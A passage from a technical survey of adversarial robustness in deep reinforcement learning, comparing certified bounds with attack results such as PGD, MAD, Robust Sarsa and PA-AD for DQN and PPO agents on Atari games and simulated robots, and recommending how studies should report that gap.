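| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 98% | 21 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Pong | CAR-DQN, relaxation | 99% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
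| RoadRunner | SA-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 20,482 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN, relaxation | 82% | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 99% | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 96% | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |

On Pong, every agent in the table had a certification rate of 0% at 3/255, yet their scores at that budget range from −19.4 to 21. A rate of 0% is therefore almost no guide to how an agent will perform. In the other two games, some agents still had certified actions at 3/255. Relaxation-trained SA-DQN had 91% of its actions certified on Freeway and 41% on BankHeist, and WocaR had 15% and 9%.

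For relaxation-trained SA-DQN on Pong, full certification ended between 1/255 and 3/255, and the attacks began to succeed between 3/255 and 5/255. The smallest harmful budget found was therefore at most five times the largest fully certified one. For the ordinary four-layer digit classifier described earlier, the attack's distance was about 16 times the certified distance. The comparison is rough, but one would expect training with bounds to narrow the gap.

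Agents with higher certification rates also don't always have higher returns. On Freeway at 1/255, relaxation-trained SA-DQN had a certification rate of 100% and a return of 30.0, while CAR-DQN trained with gradient search had a rate of 0% and a return of 33.7. The SA-DQN agent never changed its actions under attack, but its return was only 30.0 even without an attack.

The upper and lower limits meet in one case, the relaxation-trained SA-DQN agent on Pong. The bounds covered every action the agent took in its test episodes, so no attack at 1/255 could have changed their outcome. Zhang and colleagues add that certifying reward is infeasible for most tasks because the environment and its rewards are too complex.

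### Different attacks on the same agent

Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on each of their PPO agents, with the same budgets as before: random noise, a critic attack guided by the agent's own value network, MAD, Robust Sarsa (RS), and a combination of MAD and RS.

| Agent | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS + MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
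| Hopper, SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO, relaxation | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, ordinary PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

The relaxation-trained Hopper agent loses 7% of its return under MAD alone, but 67% under RS and MAD combined. The ordinary Walker2d agent would also seem robust if tested only with MAD, which lowers its return by only 3%, but RS lowers it by 80%. On Humanoid, however, MAD does nearly as much damage as RS. MAD looks for the largest change in the action, and how much a large change affects the return depends on the task.

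The choice of attack can also change which of two defences does better. Under the MAD attack, the relaxation-trained Hopper agent does better than the one trained with gradient search, but under the RS attack it does worse.

On Atari games, the PGD and MinBest attacks have much the same aim, but neither is consistently stronger. With perturbations of up to 5/255, RADIAL-DQN won every point of Pong under PGD but scored 4.9 under MinBest. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN trained with gradient search earned 2,574 under PGD and 23,218 under MinBest.

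The number of gradient steps in an attack also matters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) compares 30-step PGD with a single-step attack that starts from a random point. At 5/255, one RADIAL-DQN agent earned 24,425 under the single-step attack and 7,195 under PGD. At 15/255, a DQN agent trained against attacks earned 21,350 under the single-step attack and 1,555 under PGD.

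### Learned adversaries

A learned adversary can plan several steps ahead, but the attacker has to train it separately for each agent. The 2021 learned adversary lowered the relaxation-trained Hopper agent's return to 1,076, below the 1,224 that RS and MAD reached together.

Sun and colleagues tested many PPO agents against this adversary and against PA-AD, the attack that splits the work between a director and an actor. They also used MAD and a version of RS called Min-RS. They trained each agent 15 times and reported the median. The table shows some of their results, normalized and averaged over Hopper and Walker2d.

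| Agent | No attack | MAD | Min-RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
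| S-PPO with the SA penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| S-PPO trained against a learned adversary | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The original evidence that RADIAL-PPO is robust on simulated robots came only from the MAD attack. RADIAL-PPO still does slightly better than ordinary PPO under MAD, but both score 0.13 under the strongest attack on each agent.

In the full comparison of 18 agents, the learned adversary was the strongest attack on seven, PA-AD on six, Min-RS on five and MAD on none. In theory, no attack that uses only the current state can do more damage than the optimal adversary in the SA-MDP. So wherever Min-RS does more damage than the learned adversary, the learned adversary is not optimal, unless the difference is due to sampling error. The clearest example is the last agent in the table, which was trained against a learned adversary and resists that type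 of attack well, but loses more than half its return under Min-RS.

For image-based agents, Liang and colleagues found that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN resist PGD but remain vulnerable to PA-AD. They also report that WocaR-DQN earned 539% more than RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner, apparently under PA-AD at 3/255. WocaR-DQN earns about 44,000 without an attack, so RADIAL-DQN can't have earned much more than 7,000 under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a return of 39,560 for RADIAL-DQN under PGD at the same budget.

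However, PA-AD was not always stronger on Atari. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN agents at a larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The average normalized return of RADIAL-DQN was 0.21 under PGD and 0.25 under PA-AD, and that of SA-DQN was 0.19 under PGD and 0.22 under PA-AD.

Evaluations in 2026 still use these attacks. In September, Andam and colleagues tested their agents with RS, the learned adversary and PA-AD, which date from 2020 and 2021 but which they describe as state of the art. Newer attacks are often designed for a different goal. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark, describes attacks that are harder to detect because they keep their perturbations consistent from one step to the next. With this added restriction, they can't do more damage than the best unrestricted attack. The diffusion-based attack of 2025 can produce perturbations outside the ball, so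 its results don't measure the gap between a certificate and the worst case inside the ball.

### Where the gap arises

A certificate for the return is computed in several steps, and each can widen the gap between the certificate and what attacks achieve. The measurements below come from different networks, so multiplying them would not give the total gap.

The first source of the gap is multiplying layer norms to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. In Scaman and Virmaux's small ReLU networks, this bound was five times the steepest slope found on a grid when the network had four layers, and more than 1,000 times that slope when it had ten. Layers built to have a small Lipschitz constant can remove most of this error, as the Sandwich networks did on the square wave.

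Using a global Lipschitz constant where a local one would do loosens the certificate further. On the same ten-layer network, the steepest slope was 10.0 at the data points and 17.1 on the grid, so the global constant overstates sensitivity at the data by a factor of at least 1.7. Local methods also give tighter bounds because they account for which units can switch on or off. On two-layer classifiers, Fast-Lin certified about 12 times the distance that the layer-wise bound did.

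The next step is from a change in the scores to a change in the action. No single number describes the gap this step adds, because the scores can all change by the same amount, however large, without changing the action. Many Atari agents use a "dueling" network, which adds one estimate of the state's value to a separate advantage score for each action. The state's value cancels when actions are compared, so Oikarinen and colleagues bound only the advantage scores. For continuous actions, this step adds no gap, because the network outputs the action or its mean.

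Changing an action also doesn't always lower the return. Oikarinen and colleagues measure the effect with Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, the method finds the actions that the bounds can't rule out, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It then takes the one with the lowest score in the true state. This requires one pass per episode instead of a tree search. The table gives results at 1/255. A3C is another policy-gradient algorithm, used here with discrete actions.

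| Game | Agent | Certified | No attack | PGD | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | 0% | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 76% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 0% | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 72% | 1,037 | 975 | 852 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN, relaxation | 60% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 92% | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 |

About a quarter of RADIAL-A3C's actions in Pong had no certificate, but it still lost no points when it took the lowest-scoring possible action every time. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN's uncertified actions were enough to lose the whole reward. For ordinary A3C in Pong, the two measurements span the game's full score range, from −21 to 21.

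The greedy result is not a certificate, because it can be higher than the true worst case. The lowest-scoring action now may not lead to the lowest total reward. The result can also be too low, because loose bounds let the greedy method take actions that no allowed observation would cause. Trying every possible sequence of actions removes the overestimate and gives a true lower bound when the policy and the environment are deterministic. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two methods on the first 80 frames of Freeway, where the full search was feasible. The methods agreed in every episode at three of the five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy result was too high in the remaining three. This is encouraging, but 80 frames are too few to test the greedy method on mistakes that reduce reward only much later.

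The last part of the gap is between the tested attack and the best possible one. For the relaxation-trained Hopper agent, changing only the attack lowered the return from 3,443 to 1,076. Nobody knows how much lower a better attack could push it, and the certificate gives no useful limit because its value-loss bound for this agent is vacuous.

### Weak attacks and loose bounds

When an attack fails and the certificate fails too, the attack may be too weak or the certificate too loose. Several checks can show whether the attack is weak.

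One way to assess an attack is to check what it minimizes. The critic attack on PPO agents has the same weakness as the value-guided attack in the pruning experiments, and one Hopper agent in the earlier table earned more reward under this attack than without it. Zhang and colleagues also found an error in an earlier attack on agents with a Q-network. The attack evaluated the action's value in the false state, although the environment continues from the true one. Using the true state instead made the attack more successful.

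An attack with the right objective can still fail if its gradients are uninformative, for instance when the Q-network guiding the search is poorly trained or too erratic. Running the same attack for longer may not help. Zhang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 to 50 steps against their relaxation-trained SA-DQN agents and found essentially no further loss. In RoadRunner, the return was 44,732 with 10 steps and 44,678 with 50. This makes it unlikely that PGD had stopped too early, but an attack with a different objective might still succeed.

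Larger budgets provide another check on an attack's strength. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 5/255, so the best possible attack can't become weaker as the budget grows. On Freeway, SA-DQN trained with gradient search scored 21.1 under MinBest at 1/255, 21.3 at 3/255 and 21.8 at 5/255. It scored 7.6 under PGD at 5/255, so MinBest had missed perturbations that were far more harmful.

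A similar check compares the return under attack with the clean return. An attacker can always leave the observations unchanged, so the true worst-case return is never above the clean return. Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless saw returns rise under PGD in several games. PGD only tries to change the agent's action, and the original action may not have been the best one. They take these increases as a sign that attacks on reinforcement-learning agents have room to improve.

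On the certificate's side, a loose relaxation is probably the main cause of the gap. All the certification rates above for ordinary networks rely on relaxation bounds. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN could determine whether the action can change on frames where these bounds fail, but it may not finish in time. In the 2024 comparison, the part of the Atari network that determines the action has about 21,600 ReLUs for 84 by 84 frames, and branch and bound may have to split many of them. Running the verifier on a random sample of frames would still show how much of the gap comes from the relaxation.

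For single decisions, the available evidence suggests that the gap comes mostly from loose certificates. On the two digit classifiers small enough for the true safe distance to be computed, the attack came within about 20% of it, while Fast-Lin certified less than half of it. For whole episodes, weak attacks are a more serious problem. MAD greatly underestimated the damage to the Hopper and Walker2d agents, and PGD did the same for smoothed agents until Sun and colleagues adapted it to the smoothing noise. Attacking an episode requires finding perturbations that change the actions and also working out which changes will reduce the reward most.

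### Making the two sides comparable

To measure the gap, a study has to attack and certify the same trained policy, with the same norm and the same budget per step or per episode. Matching agents by name is not enough, because certification rates for agents with the same name can differ widely between papers. For relaxation-trained SA-DQN in RoadRunner at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 47.5%, Oikarinen and colleagues 60.2%, and the 2024 comparison 81.9%. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* repeats the 81.9% figure.

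The results for WocaR-DQN in Pong differ even more. Nie and colleagues report a certification rate of 59% at 1/255 and a score of −20.7 under PGD at 5/255, while the 2024 comparison reports 97.9% and 20.6. The 2024 comparison used a new implementation of WocaR because the original code ran on a different version of the game environment. A certification rate from one paper and a PGD score from the other would therefore not describe the same agent.

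A mismatch in norms can also make the gap look larger than it is. Sun and colleagues certify actions in the ℓ2 norm but attack mainly in the ℓ∞ norm. On an 84 by 84 greyscale image, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.05 can have an ℓ2 size of 4.2. That is more than 30 times the certified radius of 0.128 in the earlier S-DQN example, so the success of such an attack does not show that the certificate is loose.

Certificates and attack results both need to be read alongside the clean return. The 2024 comparison includes a RADIAL-DQN agent trained with a larger safety margin, three quarters of the gap between Q-values instead of half. In RoadRunner, it earned 3,992 without an attack and the same under both attacks at all three budgets. The standard RADIAL agent earned almost six times as much even at the largest budget.

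For the certificate, a study should report the bounding method, the certification rate at several budgets, the states that rate covers, and a certified return if available. On Freeway, the rate for SA-DQN trained with gradient search rises from 25.0% at 1/255 to 27.5% at 3/255. The share of truly safe actions on a fixed set of frames can't rise with the budget, so these two rates may come from different frames. Attacked returns alone, as in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, can't support a claim of higher certified robustness.

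The study should use at least one attack that targets reward and one learned adversary, and report each result separately, because an average over tasks can hide the worst case. Sun and colleagues average each attack's results over Hopper and Walker2d, then report the lowest average. If different attacks are strongest on the two robots, this number is higher than the average of each robot's lowest result.

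Results also vary widely between training runs. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, three DQN agents trained the same way against attacks at 5/255 scored 13,150, 20,160 and 375 under 30-step PGD at that budget. Reporting only the best run would make the method look reliable. Andam and colleagues run each attack for 1,000 episodes, which keeps sampling error small, but they report the agent that performs best under attack after a search over training settings. Retesting that agent against newly trained adversaries would reduce the selection bias.
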